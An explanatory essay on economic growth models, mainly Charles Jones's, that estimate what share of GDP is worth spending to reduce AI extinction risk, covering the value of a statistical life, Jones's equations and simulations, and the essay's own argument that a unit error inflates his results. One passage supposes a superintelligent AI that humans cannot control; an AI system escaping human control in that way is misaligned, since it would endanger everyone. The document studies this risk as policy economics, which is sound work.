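# How much of GDP should be spent to reduce AI existential risk: estimates from economic growth models

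## The question and the economics it rests on

A few economists have recently used standard models of consumption and growth to estimate how much a society should spend to lower the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction. They express this as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. In this literature, existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, and mitigation spending is the money or output that people give up to lower it. The best-known estimate is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he finds that at least 1% of GDP a year is worth spending in most of the cases he examines, even when he gives future generations no weight. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310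 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), in an article on Jones's work for Stanford's business school.

Jones considers two dangers from AI: people who use it to do harm, for instance by designing a lethal virus, and a superintelligent system that humans cannot control. In 2024 he asked whether a society should develop such a technology at all. His later paper assumes that somebody will build it and asks what share of each year's income should go to making it less likely to kill everyone. Jones writes that this question at first seemed too open-ended for standard economics. But people and governments routinely trade money against small risks of death, and economists have spent decades measuring how much money they trade for a given change in risk.

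### Consumption, utility and discounting

Jones models the population as a representative agent, an imagined person who has the average income and cares only about their own life. The agent divides all of their income between consumption and mitigation. If they earn $85,000 a year, roughly US GDP per head, spending 1% on mitigation takes $850 and leaves $84,150 for consumption. The agent picks the split that gives the highest expected wellbeing over the rest of their life. Since everyone in the model is identical, a social planner (an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone) would pick the same split. Real individuals acting alone would not, because one person's $850 makes almost no difference to a risk that everybody shares. The calculation therefore concerns what people should do together.

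Economists call wellbeing "utility", and they assume that each extra dollar adds less of it than the dollar before. Jones illustrates this diminishing marginal utility in his lecture slides with a household that doesn't need a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone. The same assumption implies that each additional dollar spent on mitigation reduces utility by more than the last. Someone giving up $850 at a time would cut luxuries first, but by the fortieth cut they would be losing money they need for rent and food.

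The usual formula for this is the CRRA utility function, short for "constant relative risk aversion":

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) / (1−θ)

Here c is consumption and θ is the agent's risk aversion, which governs how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. One more dollar adds utility in proportion to c^(−θ). Jones sets θ = 2, so doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter. With θ = 3 it would fall to an eighth, and with θ = 1, where economists replace the formula with the logarithm of c, it would fall to half.

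The constant ū is the value of being alive, on a scale where death counts as zero. With θ = 2 the other term is −1/c, which rises towards zero as consumption grows but never exceeds it. A year of life can therefore never be worth more than ū, however rich the agent becomes, and the only way to gain much more is to live more years. Jones's 2024 thought experiment shows how strongly this limit affects the results. He supposed that AI would raise growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. An agent with logarithmic utility would accept a 33% chance of extinction for that growth. With θ at 2 or 3, the acceptable chance drops to 2% or less, but if AI also halves death rates from disease, it rises to about 25% even at θ = 3.

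The agent also discounts future wellbeing, counting it for less than present wellbeing. Jones uses a discount factor of 0.99 a year, which is a discount rate of about 1%. A good year of life ten years from now then counts for 90% as much as the same year today, and one forty years away counts for 67%. This mild discount applies to wellbeing, not to money. A dollar is also worth less in a richer future, but θ already accounts for that.

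### The value of a statistical life

The models weigh a risk of death against a sum of money, and the standard exchange rate between the two is the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, in which 100,000 people are each willing to pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so the VSL in this group is $10 million.

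Each of these people has said what a very small change in risk is worth, and the $10 million is the sum of their answers. A $10 million VSL means paying $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The agency stresses that the figure does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death, and it has proposed replacing the term VSL with "value of mortality risk reduction".

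Most of the evidence comes from wages. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death and pays $1,000 more than a similar safe job, the workers who take it are accepting a rate of $10 million per statistical life. The EPA's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (2024) bases its central figure of $10.7 million (in 2022 dollars) on 26 estimates, 21 from labour markets and five from surveys. They range from $1.3 million to $30 million, and all date from 1974 to 1991. The agency warns that the wage studies may contain large measurement errors and that the preferences behind them may be obsolete. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated yearly for prices and incomes, now gives $14.2 million. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (January 2026)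 reported that the EPA would stop putting a money value on lives saved when it sets rules for fine particles and ozone.

The rate holds only for small risks, because people value each dollar more when they have fewer left. An agent's VSL is the utility of their remaining life divided by the utility of one more dollar today. Someone who has already given up half their consumption values an extra dollar four times as highly (with θ = 2), so they would pay only a quarter as much for the next small cut in risk. Nobody with an ordinary income could pay $10 million to escape certain death, whatever their VSL. According to the EPA, its regulations typically change people's risk by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1% risk from AI is ten times the top of that range if taken as a single event, but falls within it if spread evenly over twenty years, at 1 in 2,000 a year. It is also disputed whether a rate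 taken from scattered individual deaths applies to the death of everyone at once.

### The $100,000 example

Jones opens his paper with a calculation that needs no model. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million and AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person should be willing to pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to remove that risk. This is more than a year's GDP per person.

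People can be willing to pay more than a year's income because the payment protects all their remaining years of life, perhaps forty or more. Jones therefore spreads the payment over time. Over twenty years, $100,000 is $5,000 a year, or 5.9% of $85,000, which he gives as roughly 5% of GDP. Over ten years, it is nearly 12%. The result is proportional to the VSL, as the same calculation shows for four of the values above.

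| VSL | Worth of removing a 1% risk, per person | Per year over 20 years | Share of $85,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.34 million (lowest estimate used by EPA) | $13,400 | $670 | 0.8% |
| $10 million (Jones) | $100,000 | $5,000 | 5.9% |
| $14.2 million (Department of Transportation) | $142,000 | $7,100 | 8.4% |
| $30.2 million (highest estimate used by EPA) | $302,300 | $15,115 | 17.8% |

The opening example also leaves out timing, which Jones's formal model takes into account. A 40-year-old who would otherwise live another forty years loses only twenty if an AI catastrophe kills them twenty years from now. If every year of life counts the same, that alone would halve the figure. The EPA also expects people to value reducing a delayed risk less than reducing an immediate one.

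A larger gap is that the $100,000 is a willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to remove the risk completely. It would be the same even if there were no way to reduce the risk. The optimal share is the fraction of GDP at which one more dollar of mitigation is worth exactly the consumption given up for it, so finding it requires knowing how much the spending reduces the risk.

Suppose a programme costs $5,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9%. At a $10 million VSL, that reduction is worth $10,000 to each person, so the programme is worth funding. Another $5,000 per person would lower the risk only from 0.9% to 0.87%, which is worth $3,000, so the extra spending is not worthwhile. The right amount to spend is therefore about $5,000 per person. It would be zero if no safety work had any effect, and $50 if a fix costing $50 per person removed the whole risk. Willingness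 to pay for complete safety is $100,000 per person in all these cases.

If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, spending another dollar per person is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in ten million. In a country of 340 million people, $340 million must therefore buy at least that reduction. This is a low bar if safety research works at all, but judging whether a given project meets it requires an estimate of how much the project lowers the risk, which the VSL does not provide.

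Jones acknowledges the omission, writing that one must multiply willingness to pay by the effectiveness of the spending. His slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) label the example "incomplete" for this reason. In the slides, he describes spending a third of 1% of US GDP, or about $100 billion, as easy to justify, which is much less than 5%.

### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones supports the arithmetic by pointing to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States "spent" about 4% of GDP, in the form of lost economic activity, to fight a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so he argues that spending a similar amount on it could be worthwhile. Jones keeps the comparison in his published chapter. It shows that a rich country can give up several per cent of its output when people fear for their lives, but it is a weak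 guide to how much to spend on AI.

One difficulty is that the episode was short. According to *COVID-19 and the Macroeconomy* (Jones 2021), US GDP fell to 10% below its peak in the second quarter of 2020 and rebounded sharply in the third. The loss over the whole year was about 3.5% of annual GDP. Spending 5% of GDP every year for twenty years would total a full year's GDP, nearly thirty times as much.

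People also accepted only part of these losses in exchange for safety. Much of the caution was voluntary. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, used mobile phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million US businesses to compare neighbouring areas under different rules. Customer traffic fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explain only 7 of them. The rest seems to come from individuals who feared infection. But the 4% also includes income lost by people who had no choice, such as waiters who lost their jobs because diners stayed at home. Countries that lost more output were not reliably safer. By February 2021 the United Kingdom had lost more than 8% of a year's GDP and had over 1,700 deaths per million people, while South Korea, Japan and Norway had lost 2 to 3% and had between 25 and 100 deaths per million. Some of the lost output was damage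 done by the virus, which good policy or luck could have avoided along with the deaths.

Nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount either, as Jones acknowledges in his paper. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones (2020) point out in *Macroeconomic Outcomes and COVID-19* that even where people chose freely, the result could be far from the best one for society, because people do not fully take into account the risk of infecting others. In another 2020 paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid all the pandemic's deaths, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. This too is a willingness to pay, so it does not show what the country should have spent.

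The economist Joshua Gans reports in *i think we will be ok* that Judith Chevalier looked instead at what society spends on defence against asteroids, and inferred a value of life of about $750,000. In Jones's example, that value implies spending $375 per person a year, or 0.4% of GDP. Past behaviour can therefore support a share less than a tenth of the one Jones starts from. Asteroids are arguably the closer parallel to AI risk, since a large one could also end humanity.

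Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised a further doubt when he discussed Jones's paper at a conference. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, notes that the pandemic's deaths and the costs of avoiding them were well defined, whereas the risk from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what one would be investing in. People in 2020 knew that staying home lowered their chance of infection, but no one can say with similar confidence how much any action would reduce the risk from AI.

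## Jones's model and its published results

The $100,000 example doesn't specify how much risk a given amount of spending removes. In his 2025 paper, Jones adds this link to a standard consumption problem, using a function that gives the probability of extinction at each level of mitigation spending. The model is small enough that readers can reproduce its main result with a calculator and easily see how much each assumption contributes.

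### The choice between consumption and mitigation

The representative agent receives an income y, which may grow quickly because of AI but does not depend on the agent's actions. They spend x of it on mitigation and consume the rest, c. At the end of the first period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x). If the agent survives, the danger is over for good, and they consume all their income for the rest of their life. Earlier writers on existential risk called such a dangerous period the "time of perils", and Jones uses the phrase for the length of the first period, T, which he usually sets at ten years.

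The agent chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, subject to c + x = y

The first term is the utility of consumption now. V is the utility of the rest of the agent's life, which they enjoy only if they survive, and β discounts it because it is in the future. Death has a utility of zero, so the equation has no term for it.

Suppose the agent moves one dollar from consumption to mitigation. They lose the utility of that dollar, u′(c). The risk falls by −δ′(x), the amount of risk that one more dollar removes, and this gain in the chance of survival is worth −δ′(x)βV. As long as the gain is larger than the loss, they should move another dollar. Each dollar they give up hurts more than the last, and each dollar of mitigation removes less risk than the last, so the two eventually meet:

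u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Economists call this the first-order condition. To turn it into a share of income, multiply both sides by x, divide both by c·u′(c), and then multiply and divide the right-hand side by δ(x). With s = x/y as the share of income that goes to mitigation, the result is

s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c)

The left-hand side is mitigation spending as a fraction of consumption. On the right, η is the elasticity of the risk with respect to spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The next factor is the risk, and the last is the value of the agent's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

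Jones first fills in this formula with numbers that he regards as low. He takes an elasticity of 0.01, so that spending 1% more on mitigation would lower a 1% risk only to 0.9999%. He sets the risk at 1%. For the value of life he divides $10 million by average US consumption per person, $56,000 in 2023, and gets about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal". In the March 2025 version, he wrote only that it "could be optimal", which is the better wording because the elasticity changes with spending. A society that spends nothing on mitigation has an elasticity of zero, since 1% more than nothing is still nothing, and the elasticity rises as spending does. In the full model, with Jones's usual parameter values, it is already about 0.06 when spending reaches 1.8% of GDP.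 Finding the optimum therefore requires the whole curve that relates spending to risk.

### How spending lowers the risk

For that curve Jones uses an exponential function:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx)

The baseline risk, δ0, is the probability of extinction if nobody spends anything. The removable share, φ, is the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could eliminate. The first term is therefore the risk that spending cannot remove, and the second is the risk that shrinks as spending grows. N is the number of people who each pay x, and it appears because each person's contribution also protects everyone else. The parameter α determines how quickly spending reduces the removable risk. Jones chooses units in which N and income both equal 1, so only the product αN matters.

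It is hard to have an opinion about αN directly, so Jones derives it from a more concrete question: if a society spent one full year's GDP on mitigation, what fraction of the removable risk would disappear? He calls this fraction ξ, the effectiveness of spending. One year's GDP spread over a period of T years is a yearly share of 1/T. After that spending a fraction 1 − ξ of the removable risk should be left, so exp(−αN/T) must equal 1 − ξ, which gives

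αN = −T·ln(1 − ξ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With ξ = 0.5 and T = 10, αN is 10 × 0.693 = 6.93.

The baseline values for all the parameters, with the ranges Jones later uses in his simulations, are as follows.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, δ0 | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Removable share, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
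| Time of perils, T | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |
| Risk aversion, θ | 2 | fixed |
| Discount factor per year | 0.99 | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | fixed |

The value of life rests on decades of research, but Jones cites no evidence for the baseline values of φ and ξ.

In the baseline, half of the 1% risk is removable. Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones says in slides from August 2025. A second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625% and a third to about 0.56%. For the United States, each of these steps costs roughly $31 trillion. Spending 1% of GDP every year for ten years would lower the risk from 1% to 0.967%.

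These are pessimistic assumptions about what money can do. They also imply that returns diminish very slowly, since society has to spend a full year's GDP before the next dollar becomes half as useful as the first. The function therefore excludes the possibility that a few cheap measures would remove much of the danger early on, with further progress being expensive for a long time afterward.

### The baseline result

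Jones makes one last adjustment before solving the equation, to account for when the catastrophe happens. A 40-year-old American has about forty years left to live, which he values at 180 years of consumption. If the catastrophe comes after ten years, the victim loses only the last thirty, so he scales the value down to three quarters, or 135. Discounting by a factor of 0.99 a year for ten years multiplies this by 0.904, which leaves 122.

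With θ = 2 and income equal to 1, the utility of an extra dollar is 1/(1 − x)². Differentiating the risk function gives −δ′(x) = αNφδ0·exp(−αNx). Putting both into the first-order condition and rearranging,

exp(αNx) = αN × φδ0 × βV × (1 − x)²

where V is now in years of consumption. The baseline numbers on the right are 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 = 4.23, so the equation to solve is

exp(6.93x) = 4.23(1 − x)²

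If the agent spends 10% of income, the left-hand side is 2.00 and the right-hand side is 3.43, so more spending is worthwhile. At 20%, the left-hand side is 4.00 and the right-hand side is 2.71, so the agent is spending too much. The two sides are equal, at about 3.0, when x = 15.8%.

In Jones's baseline, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, or about $4.9 trillion a year in the United States. This removes two thirds of the removable risk, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share is this large in good part because the equation weighs one year's lost consumption against the effect of ten years' spending.

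The baseline result also depends on whether the value of a life is divided by consumption or GDP per person. Jones's model has no investment or government, so consumption equals income before any spending on mitigation, and he reports his results as shares of GDP. But he values a life at 180 years of consumption by dividing $10 million by consumption per person. Dividing by GDP per person, which is about $85,000, makes a life worth 118 years of income, and the baseline share is then about 11%.

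Unlike in Jones's 2024 thought experiment, risk aversion (θ) has little effect here, because the VSL already fixes the value of life. θ only determines how quickly cuts in consumption become painful. The optimal share is about 18% with θ = 1 and about 14% with θ = 3.

Jones also offers an approximation that makes the structure of the result easier to see:

s ≈ φδ0βV − 1/(ξT)

The first term is the willingness to pay to eliminate the removable part of the risk, which is about 60% of one year's income in the baseline. The second term, which is subtracted from the first, accounts for the limited effectiveness of spending and equals 1/(0.5 × 10), or 20%. The approximation therefore gives optimal spending of 40% of GDP. This is far above the exact 15.8% because the approximation ignores both the diminishing returns to mitigation and the fact that each further cut in consumption hurts more. Jones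 says the approximation is not valid at such a high share. It is more accurate when optimal spending is low. With a baseline risk of 0.5%, it gives 30% − 20% = 10%, and the exact solution is 8.3%.

### Results for other parameter values

Jones then changes one parameter at a time. The table below shows the published results. Solving the equation again for each row reproduces them, except for a minor discrepancy in the last row.

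| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP per year | Risk that remains | Part of the removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
| Baseline risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
| Baseline risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
| Removable share 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| Removable share 0.8 | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |
| Effectiveness 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
| Effectiveness 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |
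| VSL $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 44% |
| VSL $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 75% |
| Time of perils 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Time of perils 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 76% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% | 87% |

Every share in the table is above 5%, which Jones presents as evidence that the result is robust. But the table changes only one parameter at a time. The baseline risk, the removable share and the value of life enter the equation only as a product, so halving any one of them is equivalent and gives a share of 8.3%. If both the risk and the value of life are half as large as Jones assumes, the share falls to 0.6%, and halving all three parameters reduces it to zero.

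A longer time of perils gives society more years to spend, so the yearly share can be lower. Spending 10.2% of GDP a year for twenty years totals about two years' GDP, compared with 0.85 years' GDP for 16.9% a year over five years. A later catastrophe also takes fewer years of life from each person now alive, and those years count for less because of discounting.

In the last row, Jones supposes that the agent also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, and he values each newborn's life at twice a 40-year-old's remaining life. He leaves open the moral question of whose lives ought to count, and describes the number he uses as modest. He says this change is equivalent to tripling the value of life, but tripling 135 would give an optimal share of 27.4%, not the published 29.5%. You get 29.5% by adding twice the full 180 to the scaled-down 135, which multiplies the value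 by 3.7. The discrepancy doesn't change the row's main conclusion.

Unlike with the other parameters, the optimal share first rises and then falls as effectiveness (ξ) increases. It is 7.2% when ξ is 0.2, 15.8% at 0.5, and 12.5% at 0.8. When spending does very little to reduce risk, the agent has little reason to spend. As spending becomes more effective, each dollar buys more safety, so the agent spends more. Past a certain point, the agent has already removed most of the removable risk, and further spending could reduce only the small remainder. At ξ = 0.8, the agent eliminates 87% of the removable risk for less money than it would spend to eliminate 67% at ξ = 0.5. If a year's GDP could remove 99% of the removable risk, the optimal share would be only 6.9%.

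The share peaks at 15.9%, when ξ is about 0.47 and the other parameters are at their baseline values. Jones's baseline of 0.5 is therefore very close to the value that gives the highest spending. Nothing suggests that he chose it for this reason, since one half is the obvious choice when there is no evidence. But almost any other estimate of effectiveness, higher or lower, gives a lower share than his.

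A large optimal share therefore does not by itself imply optimism about safety research. Two people could agree on 7% of GDP even if one thinks that spending a year's GDP on it would remove a fifth of the removable risk and the other thinks it would remove nearly all of it.

### When the best amount is zero

The agent should spend nothing if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. At x = 0 the left-hand side of the equation is 1, and the right-hand side is αN × φδ0βV. Since the returns to mitigation only fall from there, the optimal share is zero whenever

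αN × φδ0βV < 1

This product is the effectiveness of spending multiplied by the willingness to pay to eliminate the removable risk. In the baseline it is 4.23. Jones replaces αN with the simpler ξT, which is a good approximation when ξ is small, and gets 3. He points out that the product would fall below 1 if φ or ξ were five times smaller, or if the baseline risk were ten times smaller.

The exact equation gives the break-even points. With everything else at its baseline value, spending nothing is best if

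- the baseline risk is below 0.24%,
- the removable share is below 0.12,
- a year's GDP would remove less than 15% of the removable risk, or
- the VSL is below $2.4 million.

In the last of these, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero, because mitigation removes too little risk per dollar to be worth buying. The simple calculation from the $100,000 example gave 0.8% of GDP a year even at the EPA's lowest VSL estimate, $1.34 million.

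Just above the break-even point, the optimal share climbs very steeply. At a baseline risk of 0.236% it is zero. At 0.258% it is already 1% of GDP, and at 0.3% it is 2.7%. Jones mentions this steepness in a footnote, where he explains that a chart of the cases in which spending should be above zero looks almost the same as his chart of those in which it should reach 0.5% of GDP. (He describes the row with a 0.5% risk as roughly the Covid-19 level. By his own figures Covid's mortality rate was about 0.3%, so 2.7% is the closer comparison.)

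The steepness comes from the slowly diminishing returns. Raising spending by 1% of GDP makes the next dollar of mitigation about 7% less useful and the loss of the next dollar of consumption about 2% worse. If the benefit of the first dollar spent exceeds the loss from forgone consumption by 10%, the benefit of the billionth exceeds it by nearly as much, and the agent spends more than 1% of GDP. If the risk function included some cheap and effective early measures, there would be many more cases in which the best policy is to spend a little, such as a few billion dollars, and fewer in which it is to spend nothing.

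### Ten million simulations

Since nobody knows the true parameter values, Jones also runs a Monte Carlo simulation, solving the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. Each of the five uncertain parameters is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range given above. For instance, the VSL can be anywhere between $5 million and $15 million, and a baseline risk of 0.1% is as likely as one of 1.9%. He repeats the simulation twice, once with concern for one future generation and once with a baseline risk of anywhere from 0 to 10%.

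| Simulation | Mean optimal share | Runs with zero spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Baseline risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Jones's best-known claim, that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios, rests on the 65.1% in the first row. That number is the fraction of a set of assumptions that support spending at least 1%, not the probability that 1% is the right policy, and it depends on how wide Jones made the ranges. Someone who thinks φ is probably below 0.2 would draw from a different set of assumptions and find 1% justified much less often.

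In nearly every run of the main case, the best policy is either to spend nothing or to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Because of the steepness, optimal spending is between zero and 1% of GDP in only 1.8% of runs. In the runs with any spending, it averages about 12% of GDP.

The simulations' mean of 8.1% is about half the 15.8% baseline, although every baseline value except the time of perils lies at or very near the middle of its range. Several of the parameters multiply each other, so a low draw for any one of them can push the optimal share to zero, and high draws for the others cannot always make up for it. High draws also add less than low draws take away, because each further cut in income is harder for a household to bear. Jones says in his conclusion that the optimal share is "more than 8%" if half the risk is removable and a year's GDP would remove half of that. Those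 are the baseline assumptions, for which his table gives 15.8%, so the 8% seems to come from the simulations.

Averaging the optimal shares also differs slightly from finding the optimal share under uncertainty. In each run, the agent knows the parameters exactly and chooses spending accordingly. A real government would have to set its budget before knowing whether the risk was 0.1% or 1.9%, so it should choose the level of spending with the highest expected wellbeing across all the possibilities. If each parameter is drawn independently from Jones's ranges, that level is about 11% of GDP. This is higher than the 8.1% average because the cases where mitigation is very valuable have a large effect on expected wellbeing, while in the cases where spending does nothing, only the money is lost.

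For the same reason, the third of runs with zero spending justify spending nothing only for someone who is confident that the risk is very low or that safety work is futile. Someone who merely thinks these things are possible should still spend money on safety, if they accept the rest of the model.

### How Jones has put the figure since

The published book chapter keeps the working paper's claim of at least 1% of GDP a year. The main change in the abstract is that Jones now places the catastrophic risk in "the next decade or two" rather than the next decade.

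Jones has often used a lower number in talks. In his August 2025 slides, he concluded that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is "straightforward to justify". That September, in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he said that one could easily justify $100 billion a year on selfish grounds alone, and guessed that the world was spending perhaps a hundredth of that (Jones 2025). In a January 2026 interview with Gilson for Stanford's business school, he again gave a figure of at least 1% of GDP, with more than 20% in some scenarios. He added that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He returned to $100 billion in his slides a month later, and again in a presentation to Stanford alumni on 1 May 2026.

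Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, is mostly about growth. Neither its abstract nor the summary by the journal's managing editor in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives a spending share. But one of the essay's arguments bears on how soon the money might be needed. Jones treats production as a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest link. AI cannot transform the economy until it has strengthened nearly all the links, which could take decades, but breaking just one, for example by hacking the financial system, may be enough to do serious harm. In a Stanford podcast published by McDowell (2026), Jones said that this realization had left him "probably more worried than I was a year ago".

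The 1% figure describes the optimal share of GDP, which is at least that high in most of Jones's simulations. The $100 billion figure, about a third of 1% of GDP, is an amount Jones thinks is clearly worth spending, whatever the optimum is. The model offers hardly any more support for the smaller amount than for the larger one. In the main case, some spending is optimal in 66.9% of the runs, so spending $100 billion can be justified in at most 66.9% of them, compared with 65.1% for a full 1% of GDP.

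The better argument for spending the smaller sum is that safety research needs to achieve less to justify it. For the United States, $100 billion a year is about $290 per person. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, that spending is worthwhile if each year's budget lowers everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 3 in 100,000.

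## Does the model count the cost for every year it is paid?

In Jones's baseline, each person gives up 15.8% of their income every year for ten years. His equation includes all the safety that ten years of spending buys but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. If it subtracted the cost for every year people pay it, the best amount to spend at his baseline values would be zero. The check that follows is original arithmetic on the March 2025 version of the paper, not a published criticism, and anyone can repeat it with a calculator.

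### The baseline in dollars

The model sets a person's income equal to average US consumption, $56,000 a year. Giving up 15.8% of that costs $8,850 a year, or about $88,000 over ten years, and reduces the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones puts a value of $7.5 million on the thirty years of life that a 40-year-old would lose in a catastrophe ten years from now, so a cut of a third of a percentage point is worth about $25,000, far less than the $88,000 the person pays for it.

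After discounting at the model's rate of about 1% a year, the ten payments are worth $84,600 today, still more than the $22,600 that the added safety is worth. Using GDP per person instead of consumption widens this gap, because 15.8% of $85,000 a year comes to $134,000 over ten years.

The spending also exceeds the paper's own estimate of willingness to pay. Jones calculates that people would give up 0.6 of one year's income, about $34,000, to eliminate all the removable risk. In the baseline they give up 1.58 years' income to eliminate two thirds of it, though they should pay no more for that than they would to eliminate all of it.

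For asteroid defence, *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) divides the total US cost over ten years by the expected number of lives saved. The same calculation for Jones's baseline, $88,000 divided by a risk reduction of 0.33 percentage points, gives about $27 million per life, three and a half times the $7.5 million he assumes.

### Where the factor of ten comes from

Jones's mistake is to use two different units. A period in the model lasts T years, and income is set to 1. Jones treats that 1 as one year's consumption when he values a life, which makes the average American's remaining life worth 180. But he treats it as the whole period's income when he works out how well spending reduces the risk. In a footnote, he gives one year's GDP as x = 1/T "since a period is T years long". Either unit would work if he used it throughout, but mixing them overstates the value of a life by a factor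 of T relative to the consumption that people give up to protect it.

The remedy is to count the loss of consumption T times in the first-order condition:

T·u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

On the right-hand side, δ′(x) contains the factor αN, which equals −T·ln(1 − ξ). The two Ts cancel, and the first dollar of mitigation is worth spending only if

−ln(1 − ξ) × φδ0βV > 1

The left-hand side is the value of the safety that the first dollar buys. In the baseline it is 0.693 × 0.005 × 122 = 0.42, or 42 cents. Each later dollar buys less safety and is harder to give up, so the agent should spend nothing. The published condition has an extra factor of ten on the left-hand side, which gives 4.23.

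Suppose people spend 1% of one year's income. This costs each person $560. It lowers the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is worth $260, or $235 after discounting.

Jones's approximation for the optimal share changes in the same way. He subtracted 20% from a willingness to pay of 60% and got 40% of GDP a year. But the 60% is a total, measured in one year's income, while the 20% is a yearly share. Spread over ten years, the 60% becomes 6% a year, and subtracting 20% gives −14%.

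Jones's first illustration, 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, falls to 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year in the United States. In slides from July 2025, he reached the same 1.8% with a higher elasticity (0.1) and a lower risk (0.1%), which also falls to 0.18%. The illustration still gives a positive number because it assumes an elasticity. In the full model, spending 0.18% of GDP produces an elasticity of only about 0.006, which is too low to justify even that amount.

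The table below applies the corrected condition to each of the cases in the paper.

| Change from the baseline | Published share | Safety bought by the first dollar | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | $0.42 | 0 |
| Baseline risk 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0 |
| Baseline risk 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 | 0 |
| Removable share 0.2 | 5.9% | $0.17 | 0 |
| Removable share 0.8 | 20.8% | $0.68 | 0 |
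| Effectiveness 0.2 | 7.2% | $0.14 | 0 |
| Effectiveness 0.8 | 12.5% | $0.98 | 0 |
| VSL $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0 |
| VSL $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 | 0 |
| Time of perils 5 years | 16.9% | $0.52 | 0 |
| Time of perils 20 years | 10.2% | $0.26 | 0 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | $1.55 | 4.9% |

Only the case with a future generation still has an optimal share above zero. That share is 4.9% of GDP with the value of life that reproduces Jones's published 29.5%, and 2.7% if the value of life only triples, as his text describes. The case with an effectiveness of 0.8 is so close to breaking even that discounting the later payments, which makes the ten years of spending about 4% cheaper, raises its optimal share from zero to between 0.1% and 0.2% of GDP. The optimal share in the other ten cases remains zero.

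### Other readings of the model

Treating x as a single payment, as Jones does when he calls it a "one-time investment" in his slides, does not justify the published figure. If people pay 15.8% of one year's income only once, it is right to count the lost consumption once, but that payment cannot reduce the risk by as much as the model attributes to it. According to the same slides, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, so spending less than a sixth of that cannot lower it to 0.67%. Under the model's risk function, the risk would fall to about 0.95%. That reduction is worth $3,900 per person, but the payment costs $8,850.

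Jones also describes the spending as yearly, which conflicts with a single payment. He recommends spending at least 1% of GDP "every year over the next decade", and he explains that the share is lower in the twenty-year case because people pay for more years. Gilson, writing after an interview with him, also describes the amount as yearly.

Another possible defence is that income in the model means ten years' income, but the value of life must then be in the same unit, so a life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18 decades of it. On this reading, the agent gives up 15.8% of $560,000, which is the full $88,000, and this does buy the published reduction in risk. But keeping the value of life at 180 would make each life worth 180 × $560,000, or about $100 million, which is more than three times the highest estimate the EPA uses.

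The published equation would also make sense if the 1% were a risk faced in each of ten years, but Jones says it is a one-time risk for "the next decade or so". With a yearly risk, each year's payment would reduce that year's risk, and it would be right to weigh one against the other. The chance of extinction over the decade would then be nearly 10%.

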